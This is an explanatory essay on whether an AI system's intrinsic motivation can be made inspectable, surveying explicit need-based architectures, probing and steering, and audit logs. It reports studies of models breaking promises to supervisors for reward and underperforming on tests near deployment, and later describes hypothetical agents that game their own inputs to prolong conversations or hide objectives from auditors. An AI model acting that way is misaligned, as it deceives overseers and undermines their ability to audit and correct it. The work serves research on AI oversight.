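# Can an AI system's intrinsic motivation be made inspectable?

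## What motivation, valuation and inspection mean in an AI system

An AI system's motivation is whatever inside it makes it act one way rather than another. The intrinsic part is what still drives it when nobody has supplied an instruction or a reward for the task at hand, such as when a household robot has a free hour or a user lets a chatbot choose between two jobs. Making that motivation inspectable would let people read it from the system's internals instead of guessing at it from behaviour. Some researchers propose designing systems that keep their needs as explicit numbers in a separate layer. Others search for drives and valuations in models that companies have already trained, while a third group doubts that there is any separate layer to find.

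Guessing a system's motives from its behaviour goes wrong because different motives can produce the same behaviour in one situation and different behaviour in another. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) illustrates this with the textbook case of CoinRun, a video game for training artificial agents. Everything the agent did in training was consistent with trying to reach either the coin or the end of the level. When testers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level.

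The same thing happens with language models. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. They trained one copy further on invented documents in which the grader (the automated process that scores a model's outputs) rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Both copies then faced a coding job that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. For a late snapshot, the first copy broke the promise 87% of the time and the second 9%. For an early snapshot, the gap was far smaller, at 40% against 24%. Someone who tested only the second copy of the late snapshot would have seen it keep its promise about 90% of the time.

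Bad behaviour can mislead just as easily. In *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, Gerson and Aditya studied DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that scored suspiciously low on arithmetic after being told that a score above 50% would block its deployment. The low scores could be a sign of self-preservation, or the model could have taken the instructions as a request to score low. When Gerson and Aditya clarified the instructions, the rate of underperformance fell from 60.5% to 4.2%.

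Models trained on the same examples can also end up with different motives. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained one copy of a small model on documents that explained certain cheese preferences by a liking for affordable things, and another copy on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on the same statements of those preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Afterwards the first copy favoured cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American political positions. The technique is not a dependable way to install a motive, however. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) found that it carries over inconsistently to principles whose application the training never demonstrates.

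### Two senses of "intrinsic motivation"

The term "intrinsic motivation" comes from psychology. *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations* (Ryan and Deci, 2000) defines it as doing an activity "for its inherent satisfactions rather than for some separable consequence". A student may do homework out of curiosity or to win a teacher's approval, and put in the same effort either way. To tell the two apart, experimenters use a "free choice" test. Participants work at a task, some of them for a reward. The experimenter then tells them the task is over and leaves them alone with it and a few distractions. The longer they spend on the task again, the more intrinsic motivation the experimenter infers, assuming they no longer have an outside reason to do it.

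That assumption is hard to apply to an AI system. Switching off the reward after training does not undo its effect on the agent, so an agent that keeps acting without reward may just be repeating behaviour that was rewarded during training.

Machine-learning researchers usually mean something narrower by intrinsic motivation. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) defines a reward as intrinsic if the system computes it only from what the agent observes during its lifetime, without using hidden properties of the environment. The simplest version rewards surprise, so the reward grows with the error in the agent's prediction of what it will observe next. *A Comparative Study of Value Systems for Self-Motivated Exploration and Learning* (Merrick, 2010) compares several such schemes on a Lego robot and describes the standard problem with rewarding surprise. Random events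 always produce large errors but offer little to learn, so a screen full of static could hold the agent's attention indefinitely. Schemes based on learning progress instead reward improvement in the predictions, so static stops producing reward once the predictions stop improving. Another quantity, empowerment, measures how much an agent's actions can determine what happens next. An agent in the middle of an open grid, with four moves that lead to four different squares, has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment.

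Designers either add this kind of reward to the task's own reward as a bonus or use it alone, as *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) explains. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) warns against confusing why an agent acts (intrinsic or extrinsic) with where the reward is located (internal or external). A robot that calculates its own reward for keeping its battery full has an internal reward, but Ryan and Deci would call its motivation extrinsic because a full battery is a separable outcome.

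*Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation in Intelligent Systems* (Lieberman, 2020) uses "intrinsic motivation" more loosely, contrasting a system's own internal goals with goals that an outside entity gives it. The debate over inspectability concerns motivation in roughly this looser sense. A novelty bonus is easy to inspect because a programmer wrote the formula, but it is hard to tell what the bonus, or any other reward, has produced in the trained system.

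### Reward, value signal, drive, goal and policy

Five words tend to run together here, and a small robot that maps a building and recharges itself will keep them apart.

During training, engineers reward the robot with one point for each new room and take away ten points whenever its battery runs flat. Training adjusts the robot to increase the expected total reward, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number no greater than 1, makes later points count for less. After training, the robot will behave the same way even if the engineers stop awarding points. Højmark and colleagues note that a model can reliably earn high reward without representing reward internally. They reserve the term "reward-seeking" for models that do represent the grader and act on that representation.

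A value signal is an internal quantity that tracks how good a situation or an option is by some standard. In reinforcement learning (training by reward), the usual standard is expected future reward if the robot keeps acting as it does now. A distant corridor is then a bad place to be with an empty battery. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) uses another standard, which is how favourable a thing is to the model in its current context. The paper calls a representation of this favourability evaluative. Representing an ice cream as good is evaluative, while representing it as cold is descriptive. If every good ice cream in the data is also cold, an observer who finds a number that rises for ice cream cannot tell whether it tracks goodness or coldness.

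A drive makes the system continue, stop or change course. The robot's battery deficit is a drive if it causes the robot to break off mapping and turn back. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) models its agents on biological drives, in which a motivational signal grows as energy runs low, biases behaviour toward restoring energy, and weakens as the depletion slows. In *From personas to intentions* (2026), Pfau and co-authors use "priorities" for the ordering that determines which drive takes precedence when two conflict, and treat it as a separate part of a model's motivational structure. The distinction is useful because we can predict very little from a list of drives without knowing their priorities.

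The goal is the outcome the behaviour aims for, here reaching the charger. The policy is the rule that turns the camera image and battery reading into wheel movements. Every system that acts has a policy, but it may have nothing else from this list. A long enough table of reflexes ("charger on the left, turn left") would get the robot to its charger without a stored goal or a drive. A visitor would still say the robot wanted to charge.

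A valuation layer is a part of the system that holds the drives or value signals separately from its knowledge and reasoning. Merrick's robots are designed with a "value system" that identifies which stimuli matter and triggers goals, and a separate behavioural system that pursues those goals by reflex, learning or planning. With this design, an inspector at least knows which part of the system to examine.

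### Activations, directions and the tools for reading them

A language model has no such layout. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of thousands of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which revises them based on the surrounding text. It then uses the final list to compute a probability for every possible next token. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. A programmer can print all of them and still not know what they mean, because they are unlabeled.

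Some of the meaning lies in patterns across many numbers, called directions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field that tries to reverse-engineer such models, reports that directions can influence properties like sentiment, refusal and sycophancy. A direction is a list of numbers as long as the list of activations. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products measures how strongly the direction is present. For example, with three numbers instead of thousands, activations of (2, 5, 1) and a direction of (1, 0, −1) give 2 + 0 − 1 = 1.

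A probe finds a useful direction from examples. Gilg and colleagues offered Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, pairs of tasks and recorded which one it chose to do. From the choices they worked out a score for each task, high for the tasks that the model usually picked. They then took the model's activations at the end of each task's text and fitted the simplest kind of probe:

predicted score = w · x + b

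Here x is the list of activations, w is the direction and b is a constant. The predicted score is the readout. On tasks not used in the fitting, the readout correlated with the model's actual preferences at about 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match.

A good correlation shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes this as a limitation of probes in general.

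Steering tests whether a direction influences the model's choices. Gilg and colleagues added their direction to the activations over the text of one task and subtracted it over the text of the other. At the strongest setting in their main result, the change was 6% of the activations' average size. The chance that the model chose a given task went from about 1% when they steered against it to about 99% when they steered toward it, while a random direction of the same size had no effect. This is strong evidence that the direction can change choices in this model. It is weaker evidence about how the model chooses without steering, because an added direction may disturb several features at once or work through an unintended pathway, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions.

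Removing a direction comes closer to showing how the model works when undisturbed. Researchers delete the direction, or the information it carries, and check whether normal behaviour suffers. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes such an experiment on BERT, an older language model. The experimenters confirmed that BERT's activations encoded whether a noun was singular or plural, erased that information at different layers, and measured the effect on matching verbs to their subjects. A drop in performance is good evidence that the model uses the information, but the absence of a drop is harder to interpret, because the model may not use it or may have a backup that takes over when the usual part is missing. Current methods for tracing a model's circuits handle backup behaviour badly, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025).

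### Four things "inspectable" can mean

Mikeda and Goertzel (2026), in *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*, ask that a system's motivational state exist as "inspectable control structure" and not merely as text that the system can generate about itself. That short phrase can carry four different claims:

1. People can read the state. There is a definite place to look, and what they find there has a form they can understand.
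2. The reading is accurate. A number labelled "need for energy" tracks the need for energy, and not something that usually accompanies it.
3. The state governs behaviour. Ordinary actions depend on it, and changing it changes them in the way its label would lead one to expect.
4. Nothing else governs behaviour. No other influence reaches the system's actions by a route that bypasses the readout.

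The available tests only partly match these claims. *Language Models as Models of Language* sets out what different results establish, following criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. A successful probe is evidence that the activations carry the information. Worse performance after that information is removed is evidence that the system uses it. If performance improves when researchers push a mistaken readout toward the truth, the system had been acting on an inaccurate state. These tests all concern a state that somebody has already picked out. Experiments on the readout alone cannot establish that nothing else governs, because that claim is about the rest of the system.

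### A robot with two urges

The mapping robot is simple enough to check against all four claims. Suppose it has two needs and computes an urge for each:

urge = weight × (target − current level)

This simplifies the formula in Mikeda and Goertzel, who first pass the gap through a curve so that a large deficit can count for disproportionately more than a small one. The robot's energy is 0.3 against a target of 0.8, with a weight of 2, so the energy urge is 2 × 0.5 = 1.0. The gap in its knowledge of the building is 0.4, with a weight of 1, so that urge is 0.4. A screen on the robot's back displays both urges. The engineers have hand-written a one-line policy that tells the robot to serve the larger urge, so it goes to charge. Once its energy passes 0.6, the energy urge drops below 0.4 and the robot returns to mapping.

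With a working battery sensor, this robot is inspectable in every sense on the list. If the sensor sticks at 0.3 while the battery is full, only accuracy is lost. People can still read the robot's urges, and the urges still govern its behavior, since it sits on its charger when it doesn't need to.

Now suppose the engineers replace the one-line rule with a learned policy whose inputs are the camera image and the two urges. In the training building, the charger stands in a dead end that the robot enters only when its battery is low, so heading for any charger in view earns as much reward as comparing the urges would. The policy learns to head for a charger when one is in view and to follow the larger urge otherwise.

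| Energy | Charger in view? | Energy urge | Knowledge urge | Larger urge | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | yes | 1.0 | 0.4 | energy | goes to charge |
| 0.3 | no | 1.0 | 0.4 | energy | looks for a charger |
| 0.7 | yes | 0.2 | 0.4 | knowledge | goes to charge |
| 0.7 | no | 0.2 | 0.4 | knowledge | maps the building |

When a charger is in view, the robot's urges no longer affect what it does, although every number on the screen is still correct. An engineer who watches the robot in the training building sees an energy urge of 1.0 and a robot rolling toward its charger, and naturally assumes that the urge caused the movement. The mismatch appears only when someone puts a well-charged robot in front of a charger, which never happened in training.

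A probe would not reveal that the robot approaches a visible charger regardless of its energy urge. The policy receives the urges as inputs, so a probe could probably recover them easily from its activations, even when they don't affect behaviour. Setting the energy urge to zero while the charger is in view would reveal this, because the robot would keep rolling toward the charger. In a corridor with no charger in sight, the same intervention sends the robot back to mapping. An engineer who ran the test only there would conclude that the urge governs behaviour in general, when the test shows this only for such corridors.

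## The case for building motivation as explicit state

The mapping robot stopped being inspectable when its engineers replaced a one-line rule with a learned policy. To avoid this, some designers keep the rule explicit. They store a system's needs as named variables, write out the procedure that turns those variables into a choice, and log both at every step. An engineer can then find out why the system did something by looking up the numbers and redoing the arithmetic.

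When motivation is built as explicit state, the engineer doesn't need the steering and removal experiments that a trained network would require. The engineer can tell that the robot's energy urge affects its choice because a programmer wrote the line of code that compares the two urges.

Some safety researchers think motivation must be built as explicit state. *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs*, a proposal for agents that do not maximize any single score, holds that designers must hard-code the algorithm that picks actions rather than let it emerge from training. People would then know the principles behind the agent's decisions in advance, and could verify or even prove some of their properties. This rules out an agent made of a single transformer (the kind of network behind today's language models), because decision-making has to stay separate from knowledge.

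Some evidence also suggests that people understand a machine better when they can see its drives. In *Improving Robot Transparency*, Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017) used a small tracked robot that searches for humans. It runs on six hand-written drives, such as sleeping, roaming and protecting its motors, each with a priority and a condition that triggers it. Some participants watched only the robot, while others also saw a live display of its active drives. A researcher who did not know who had seen the display scored participants' explanations of the robot's behaviour from 0 to 6. The display raised the average score from 1.86 to 3.39 among 45 people who watched a video, and from 1.89 to 3.52 among 55 who watched in person. *Using Other Minds* also found a benefit in a diverse international sample, both from a visual display and from a robot that described its state aloud.

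Many participants still misunderstood the robot. One with a technical degree thought it was making a 3D map and might be about to throw something into a bucket. Among those who watched in person, the display raised the share who said they understood the robot's aim from 50% to 89%, but their average score was under 60% of the maximum.

### From PSI to MetaMo

The most developed family of explicit designs goes back to the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner. *PSI* (Dörner and Güss, 2013) describes his PSI theory as a formal architecture that covers motivation and emotion as well as thinking, and starts from five basic human needs. Joscha Bach built on the theory in MicroPsi, a design for artificial agents. Each need in MicroPsi works like a tank that empties over time. Good events fill it, bad events drain it, and the gap between its full and current levels produces an urge. The architecture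 diagram in *MicroPsi FutureAI Spring 2016* (Bach, 2015) shows an urge sensor alongside the sensor for perception, and a separate mechanism that selects the motive to act on.

MicroPsi also distinguishes how strong an urge is from how urgent it is. A slightly thirsty traveller has a weak urge to drink, but it becomes urgent at the last well before a desert.

*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) compares several cognitive architectures (designs for a whole mind) and finds that MicroPsi has the most detailed account of motivation. Schaat, Doblhammer and Dietrich (2014), in *A Multi-level Model of Motivations and Valuations for Cognitive Agents*, point out that MicroPsi's needs are all hard-wired. This makes inspection easier because the list of needs is complete from the start, but unlike an agent with learned drives, a MicroPsi agent cannot acquire new ones.

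OpenPsi carried the same model into OpenCog, an open framework for building general AI that Ben Goertzel helped create. MetaMo then added a mathematical layer that treats the agent's goals and mood-like settings as one joint state and imposes a stability condition on how that state may change. It also adds two opposing "overgoals". Individuation favours keeping a stable identity and respecting limits, while transcendence favours exploration and growth.

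Other traditions make different parts explicit. A belief-desire-intention agent records what it believes, what it wants and what it has committed to doing. An inspector can read that a delivery robot believes the parcel is at the dock and intends to fetch it. Mikeda and Goertzel keep this clear vocabulary but object that it doesn't explain where desires come from or why they grow stronger.

CLARION, the architecture of the cognitive scientist Ron Sun, does have such an account. *Motivational Representations within a Computational Cognitive Architecture* proposes implicit drives from which the agent generates explicit goals as situations arise. Wilson, Helie and Sun, in *The Motivational and Meta-Cognitive Subsystems*, give a formula for the drives:

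drive strength = gain × stimulus × deficit + baseline

In their example, the drive to belong to a group has a gain of 0.50 and a baseline of 0.20. If an agent has a deficit of 0.8 and meets a stimulus of 0.5, the drive's strength is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.40. In their preferred method, each drive's vote for a goal is proportional to the drive's strength and to how well that goal has satisfied it in the past. The current goal gets a bonus so that the agent does not keep switching goals.

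"Implicit" here means that the agent has little access to how its drives arise. An engineer can still print the value 0.40, so a motivational state can be inspected from outside even if the agent could not report it. The engineer's view is also limited, because the subsystem that sets goals contains both written rules and implicit decision networks, and the networks usually take control.

Most chatbots have neither kind of structure. Whatever motivates them is in the prompt or the trained network. Mikeda and Goertzel see a similar gap in newer agents built on language models. In Generative Agents, for example, a language model infers the characters' apparent goals from stored memories. An agent called D2A has desires, but they are prompted text and don't come from a lasting deficit. Inner Thoughts, a system that lets an agent join a conversation unprompted, reduces motivation to a single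 number.

### Ten stages from message to reply

In June 2026, Mikeda and Goertzel published a reworking of OpenPsi and MetaMo for agents that mostly talk. Instead of needs for food and rest, the agent tracks needs for competence, uncertainty reduction, affiliation, affinity (the quality of its rapport with the user), legitimacy (staying within ethical and safety bounds), nurturing and aesthetic coherence. The current values of these needs make up the need vector. The agent tries to keep each need within an acceptable band rather than maximize it, so an agent that has comforted someone enough should stop.

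Their main illustration is CompanionAgent, a meditation guide whose student opens a session in distress. The system goes through ten stages:

1. **Perception** encodes the student's message along with context and memory, and picks up signs of distress.
2. **Need estimation** finds growing gaps in nurturing, affinity and competence, and turns the gaps into urges.
3. **Cognitive modulation** sets the agent's general posture, here alert, careful and attentive to the student.
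4. **Feeling construction** sums up the posture in a word, "concern".
5. **Appraisal** interprets the situation and tags it as user distress.
6. **Candidate generation** lists possible actions, such as Empathize, GuideBreath and StaySilent.
7. **Scoring and selection** picks one, in this case Empathize-then-GuideBreath.
8. **Execution** carries it out.
9. **Outcome evaluation and learning** compares the change in needs that the agent expected with the change that occurred, and adjusts its habits.
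10. **Governor blending** limits how far the motivational state moves before the next turn.

The same stages can produce a different character. ResearchAgent, the other example, puts more weight on reducing uncertainty and less on nurturing. When a user asks it for the literature on sleep and memory, it first asks a question to narrow the topic. A designer who wants more of that behaviour knows to raise the weight on reducing uncertainty.

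The urge in stage 2 comes from a formula that the mapping robot used in simplified form:

uᵢ = ωᵢ · φᵢ(tᵢ − nᵢ)

For each need i, the target tᵢ, current value nᵢ and weight ωᵢ work as they did for the robot. The new term, φᵢ, is a curve that was missing from the robot's version. For example, if φ(gap) = 1/(1 + e^(−10(gap − 0.5))), doubling the gap from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the urge from about 0.05 to 0.27.

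Mikeda and Goertzel call n a deficit and then subtract it from the target, which makes sense only if n is the current level of satisfaction. A programmer who took "deficit" literally would build an agent whose urge shrank as its need grew. The slip is easy to fix, but it shows that people must still define explicit state correctly. An auditor who finds "Nurturing: 0.9" in a log can't use it without knowing whether it means the need is nearly satisfied or badly neglected.

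### Posture first, interpretation second

The posture set in stage 3 consists of six modulators. They do not change what the agent pursues, only how it goes about it.

| Modulator | What it regulates | What it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | how positive or negative the agent's evaluations are | balance of pleasure and pain signals from the needs |
| Arousal | speed and readiness to act | sum of the urges |
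| Dominance | whether to approach or avoid | expected reward and current competence |
| Resolution level | detail versus speed | urge strength minus urgency |
| Focus | how firmly it holds its goals, and how sure it must be before asserting something | strength of the main goal, and urgency |
| Exteroception | attention to the user versus its own reflection | ratio of needs it can address externally to those it can address internally |

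Modulation happens before appraisal and, unlike appraisal, involves no reasoning about the situation. The modulators are summary statistics of the needs and urges. Appraisal then takes the resulting posture as one of its inputs. So if a student writes "I don't see the point of this", an agent whose last three suggestions failed may take it as a rejection, while one that has been doing well takes it as a question.

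This split helps an auditor trace a strange interpretation to its source, because the log records the agent's posture separately from its appraisal of the message. The auditor can rerun the appraisal on the same message with neutral modulators. If the strange interpretation disappears, the posture caused it. If it persists, the fault is in the appraisal or in something else that feeds it, such as the agent's memory of the user.

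The feeling word from stage 4 deserves less trust. Mikeda and Goertzel say that feelings prepare the agent's decision, but they also call them a readout that updates nothing directly, and none of their later equations takes the feeling as an input. Deleting the word "concern" would leave the selected action unchanged. An auditor should treat the word as a convenient label for the needs and modulators, which do enter the later equations.

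### Scoring an action

CompanionAgent first chooses a typed action (a labelled act such as Empathize or ChallengeBelief) and then produces the wording, so its log can record the chosen action as well as the text. This matters most when the agent chooses StaySilent. An ordinary chatbot that produces no output leaves nothing to examine, but CompanionAgent's log would show that it weighed StaySilent against other actions and chose it.

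Each action gets a score:

Score(a) = Σᵢ wᵢ · (∏ⱼ Cᵢⱼ)^(1/pᵢ) · ∏ₖ (1 − Dᵢₖ)

The Cs are considerations in favour of the action with respect to goal i, and pᵢ is the number of them. The Ds are discouragements, or objections. The wᵢ are the weights of the goals.

Suppose CompanionAgent is considering ChallengeBelief with a single goal of weight 1. Challenging the belief would be very helpful if it worked (0.9), but the student does not seem ready to hear it (0.4). The rule multiplies the two values and takes the square root, √0.36 = 0.6. This geometric mean penalizes imbalance more than an ordinary average, which would give 0.65. With considerations of 1 and 0, the geometric mean would be 0 and the ordinary average 0.5. If the student is also distressed, a discouragement of 0.8 lowers the score to 0.6 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.12.

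A log entry for the whole decision might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Entry | Logged value |
|---|---|
| Strongest urge | nurturing, 0.7 |
| Appraisal | user distress |
| ChallengeBelief | considerations 0.9 and 0.4; discouragement 0.8; score 0.12 |
| Empathize | considerations 0.5 and 0.5; no discouragement; score 0.50 |
| Selected action | Empathize |
| Change in nurturing | expected +0.20, actual +0.05 |

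An auditor can work out from this that the objection determined the agent's choice, since without it ChallengeBelief would have scored 0.6 and won. The exact size of the objection hardly mattered, because anything above about 0.17 would have brought ChallengeBelief below 0.50. The last row shows that the agent overestimated how much its empathy would help. A chatbot asked to explain its decision could produce a similar story, but nobody could recompute the decision from it.

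The log still omits a lot. The paper does not specify how the agent arrives at 0.9 for helpfulness, and the log does not record actions that were never on the list of candidates.

Written rules also contain mistakes, but people can find them by checking the arithmetic by hand. Mikeda and Goertzel want discouragements to work almost like vetoes, especially for legitimacy and safety. In their formula, however, a discouragement reduces only the term for its own goal. Suppose a meditation agent could recommend a change of medication, which scores 0.9 for nurturing and 0.6 for legitimacy, and a serious objection multiplies the legitimacy score by 0.2, reducing it to 0.12. Referring the student to a doctor scores 0.4 for nurturing and 0.6 for legitimacy. With equal weights of 1, the agent would choose the medication advice, by 1.02 to 1.00. If the objection applied to the action's whole score,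 the medication advice would score only (0.9 + 0.6) × 0.2 = 0.30, and the agent would choose the referral. The best argument for explicit motivation may be that a reader can find a loophole like this and propose a repair before anyone has built the agent.

A further complication is that the score is only half of the selection process. The agent blends a fast preference, driven by its most pressing need, with a slow one that weighs all its goals:

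π = λ · π_fast + (1 − λ) · π_slow

The fast share λ rises with urgency and arousal and falls when the situation calls for careful thought, for instance because it is ambiguous or risks breaching legitimacy. The designers choose a coefficient for each of these three quantities, and an S-shaped curve converts the weighted total into a share between 0 and 1. If all three coefficients are 2, urgency is 0.9 and arousal is 0.8, then λ is about 0.95 when the need for careful thought is low (0.2) and still about 0.83 when it is high (0.9).

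The agent weighs objections in the slow path. At these settings, that path would carry 17% of the weight in the kind of emergency where an objection might matter most. Different coefficients would fix this, and an auditor can check the logged λ to see whether the problem has been fixed.

### Keeping the state stable

An audit done today is of little use if tomorrow's conversation can send the agent's motives somewhere else entirely. The governor in stage 10 addresses this by mixing the proposed motivational state with the old one:

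new state = (1 − α) × old state + α × proposed state

Individuation lowers α and transcendence raises it. If arousal is 0.5, the proposed value is 0.9 and α is 0.14, arousal rises only to 0.556.

MetaMo's contraction condition is more demanding than a speed limit. Write F for one full update, in which the agent appraises its situation and then decides, and d(x, y) for the distance between two motivational states. The condition is:

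d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c · d(x, y) + ε, with c < 1

If two copies of the agent start in different moods and go through the same conversation, the difference between them after each turn must be at most c times the previous difference, plus a small allowance ε. With c = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, an initial difference of 1 falls to at most 0.6, then 0.4, then 0.3, and so on toward 0.2. In general, this upper bound approaches ε/(1 − c).

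Without the allowance, this is the condition in the contraction mapping theorem. Goertzel (2024) explains in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* that a system that satisfies this condition has exactly one resting state and reaches it by repeated updating. With the allowance, the two copies are still sure to end up near each other, but there may be no single state where they come to rest.

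If the condition held, auditors could generalize from their tests, because a small disturbance in the agent's mood would die out. But the condition would not make the motives good, since an agent that always drifted toward craving praise could also satisfy it.

Slow blending does not guarantee the condition either. If the proposed update doubled the difference between two moods, then with α = 0.14 the difference could grow by 14% per turn, since 0.86 + 0.14 × 2 = 1.14. Similar moods also do not always lead to similar actions. When two candidates score 0.50 and 0.49, a tiny change in mood can reverse the choice, and the two copies then do quite different things. Mikeda and Goertzel acknowledge that they have not completed the mathematics connecting their scoring rule to the contraction guarantee. Until somebody does, nobody can assume that the agent has the stability they want it to have.

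### Where the learned parts come back in

The arithmetic in the middle of this design is transparent, but the design also needs a way to turn a student's message into numbers and a label like Empathize into sentences. In singnet's *MetaMo Prototype*, experimental code for a research assistant, language models handle both steps. A language model first rates the user's query for urgency, complexity, ambiguity and need for evidence. A hand-written engine uses these ratings to update its goals and modulators, scores seven actions such as respond, clarify and search, and returns the highest-scoring action with diagnostics. A language model then carries out that action, although searching and verifying are only simulated so far.

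The explicit part thus sits between two calls to a language model. If the first call rates a vague question as 0.2 for ambiguity, the engine may answer when it should have asked for clarification. The log will show the 0.2 and a correct calculation based on it. An auditor can catch the bad rating by having people rate the same queries, but that is ordinary testing of a learned system, and it has to include the kinds of query the model gets wrong.

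The log may also show "clarify" when the model asks the user a leading question. The label describes the action the engine selected, which may differ from the one the user received.

Mikeda and Goertzel's fuller design has additional entry points. A language model helps expand the list of candidate actions, so it can influence the outcome by leaving some out. Learning in stage 9 adjusts the agent's habits and its preferences for certain actions in certain contexts. Anyone can still read these numbers, but after months of conversations they would reflect thousands of small adjustments, and an auditor would need the whole history to explain them. Outcome evaluation also depends on judging whether the student feels better. If a learned component makes that judgement badly, its errors will strengthen the wrong habits.

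### Concessions and the problem of gaming

Mikeda and Goertzel call the design an architectural synthesis with partial formalization, not a complete implemented system. The distressed student illustrates how the stages should fit together, but there is no experiment yet showing that they do. The set of modulators and the appraisal categories are provisional. The most serious limitation for an auditor is that, by Mikeda and Goertzel's own account, value and legitimacy remain underformalized. Legitimacy is supposed to keep the agent within ethical bounds, so how much an auditor can learn from a log entry reading "legitimacy: satisfied" depends on how well legitimacy is defined.

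They also worry that a system could learn to appear to follow its explicit motivation while pursuing a hidden objective. They therefore propose keeping the design inspectable at several levels. Auditors should be able to examine the motivational state, the selected actions, the confidence attached to them and the limits imposed by the governor.

That helps when the levels disagree. If the nurturing need has been satisfied for ten turns and the agent keeps choosing Empathize, the mismatch suggests that something else is driving the choice. It helps much less when a single corrupted input feeds all the levels. Suppose the component that reads messages has learned to overestimate distress whenever a user is about to leave, because comforting people keeps them talking. The nurturing urge will rise, appraisal will register distress, Empathize will win and the governor will detect nothing unusual.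 The traces will all be consistent, even though the agent is in effect pursuing longer conversations. To discover this, an auditor would have to suspect the distress estimates and compare them with the actual messages.

Systems that can rewrite themselves pose a harder problem. The aspiration-based proposal relies on a decision algorithm that training cannot change, but Goertzel doubts that fixed components or guardrails will keep working in systems at or above the human level. A system with both fixed and adaptable parts will often adjust the adaptable parts to get around the fixed ones, or persuade someone to change the "unchangeable" parts. Goertzel would instead give such systems metagoals, which are goals about how their goals may change, but concedes that the supporting proofs are only sketches.

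Goertzel also does not expect every goal to be explicit. Mikeda and Goertzel's design borrows its reasoning system from Hyperon, the successor to OpenCog. Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023) write in *OpenCog Hyperon* that they intend Hyperon to pursue both goals that it represents explicitly and goals that arise implicitly as it organizes itself. An implicit goal could shape what the agent does without appearing in the need vector.

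## The case for a separate drive that learns

An agent with an explicit list of needs, like MicroPsi's, cannot acquire a need that its designers left out. Some researchers therefore propose to fix which part of a system holds its motivation and let training supply most of the content. An inspector would still know which part to examine.

The idea of a separate drive that learns is modeled on human motivation. Many adults want to get out of debt, which no baby wants, and they presumably learned to want it by building on inborn responses to things like hunger, pain and other people's approval.

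### A fixed cost and a trainable critic

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposes an agent that uses separate modules to plan its actions. The actor proposes a series of actions, the world model predicts the resulting situations, and the cost module rates those situations with a single number for the agent's discomfort. The actor revises the series to lower that number, carries out the first action, and starts again.

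LeCun calls the number energy, and it has two parts:

energy = intrinsic cost + critic's forecast

Programmers write the intrinsic cost, and training never changes it. It measures the discomfort of the current situation. LeCun suggests it could be high near extreme heat, and low when the agent has a full battery, meets something new or perceives joy in people nearby. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* also lists damage to the agent and violations of hard-coded constraints as sources of discomfort. The critic, by contrast, is a module trained to predict future intrinsic cost. It learns from the agent's memory, which pairs past situations with the discomfort that followed.

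Suppose the mapping robot reaches a fork with its battery low. On the left is an unexplored wing, where novelty would keep the intrinsic cost down to 0.1, but the critic has learned from similar trips and predicts a future cost of 0.9. On the right is the charger, with an intrinsic cost of 0.3 and a predicted future cost of 0.2. The robot goes right because the total there is 0.5, compared with 1.0 on the left. An inspector who read only the hand-written intrinsic cost would have predicted that the robot would go left.

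LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors" (quoted by the safety researcher Steve Byrnes in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*). Immutability also helps an inspector, who can read the hand-written part once and rely on it afterwards. Engineers can also check the critic's forecasts against what the robot later experiences. If the critic forecasts a discomfort of 0.9 and the robot then experiences 0.2, the forecast was wrong, and engineers can count such errors. They can't do this for plans the robot rejected, because those plans were never carried out.

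The fixed part's formula never changes, but like CompanionAgent's needs, it depends on learned parts for its input, here the perception module and the world model. If a learned detector for joy came to respond to any wide-open mouth, the robot would seek out people who are screaming, even though the programmers' rule that joy is good had not changed.

Another module, the configurator, prepares the others for each task and may adjust both halves of the cost. In slides for an April 2022 talk, LeCun (2022) drew the cost module as a row of separate hard-wired drives next to a row of trainable costs. If the configurator can turn these up or down, an inspector needs its current settings as well as the formulas. For example, the robot at the fork would go left if novelty were turned up far enough.

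The slides also include a shortcut in which engineers use good actions the agent found by slow planning as examples to train a policy that acts directly. A robot running on that policy no longer evaluates the cost of each move, so the cost module may explain how it acquired a habit but not what it is doing now.

According to *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), a set of lecture notes on the proposal, changes in the critic stand for the influence of culture, norms and other people. If so, many of the motives people would most like to inspect, such as loyalty or a sense of fairness, would develop in the learned half. An inspector could learn from LeCun's design where these motives would be and what the critic's training rewards, but not which features of a situation the critic has learned to treat as good or bad signs.

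### Forecasts that double as motives

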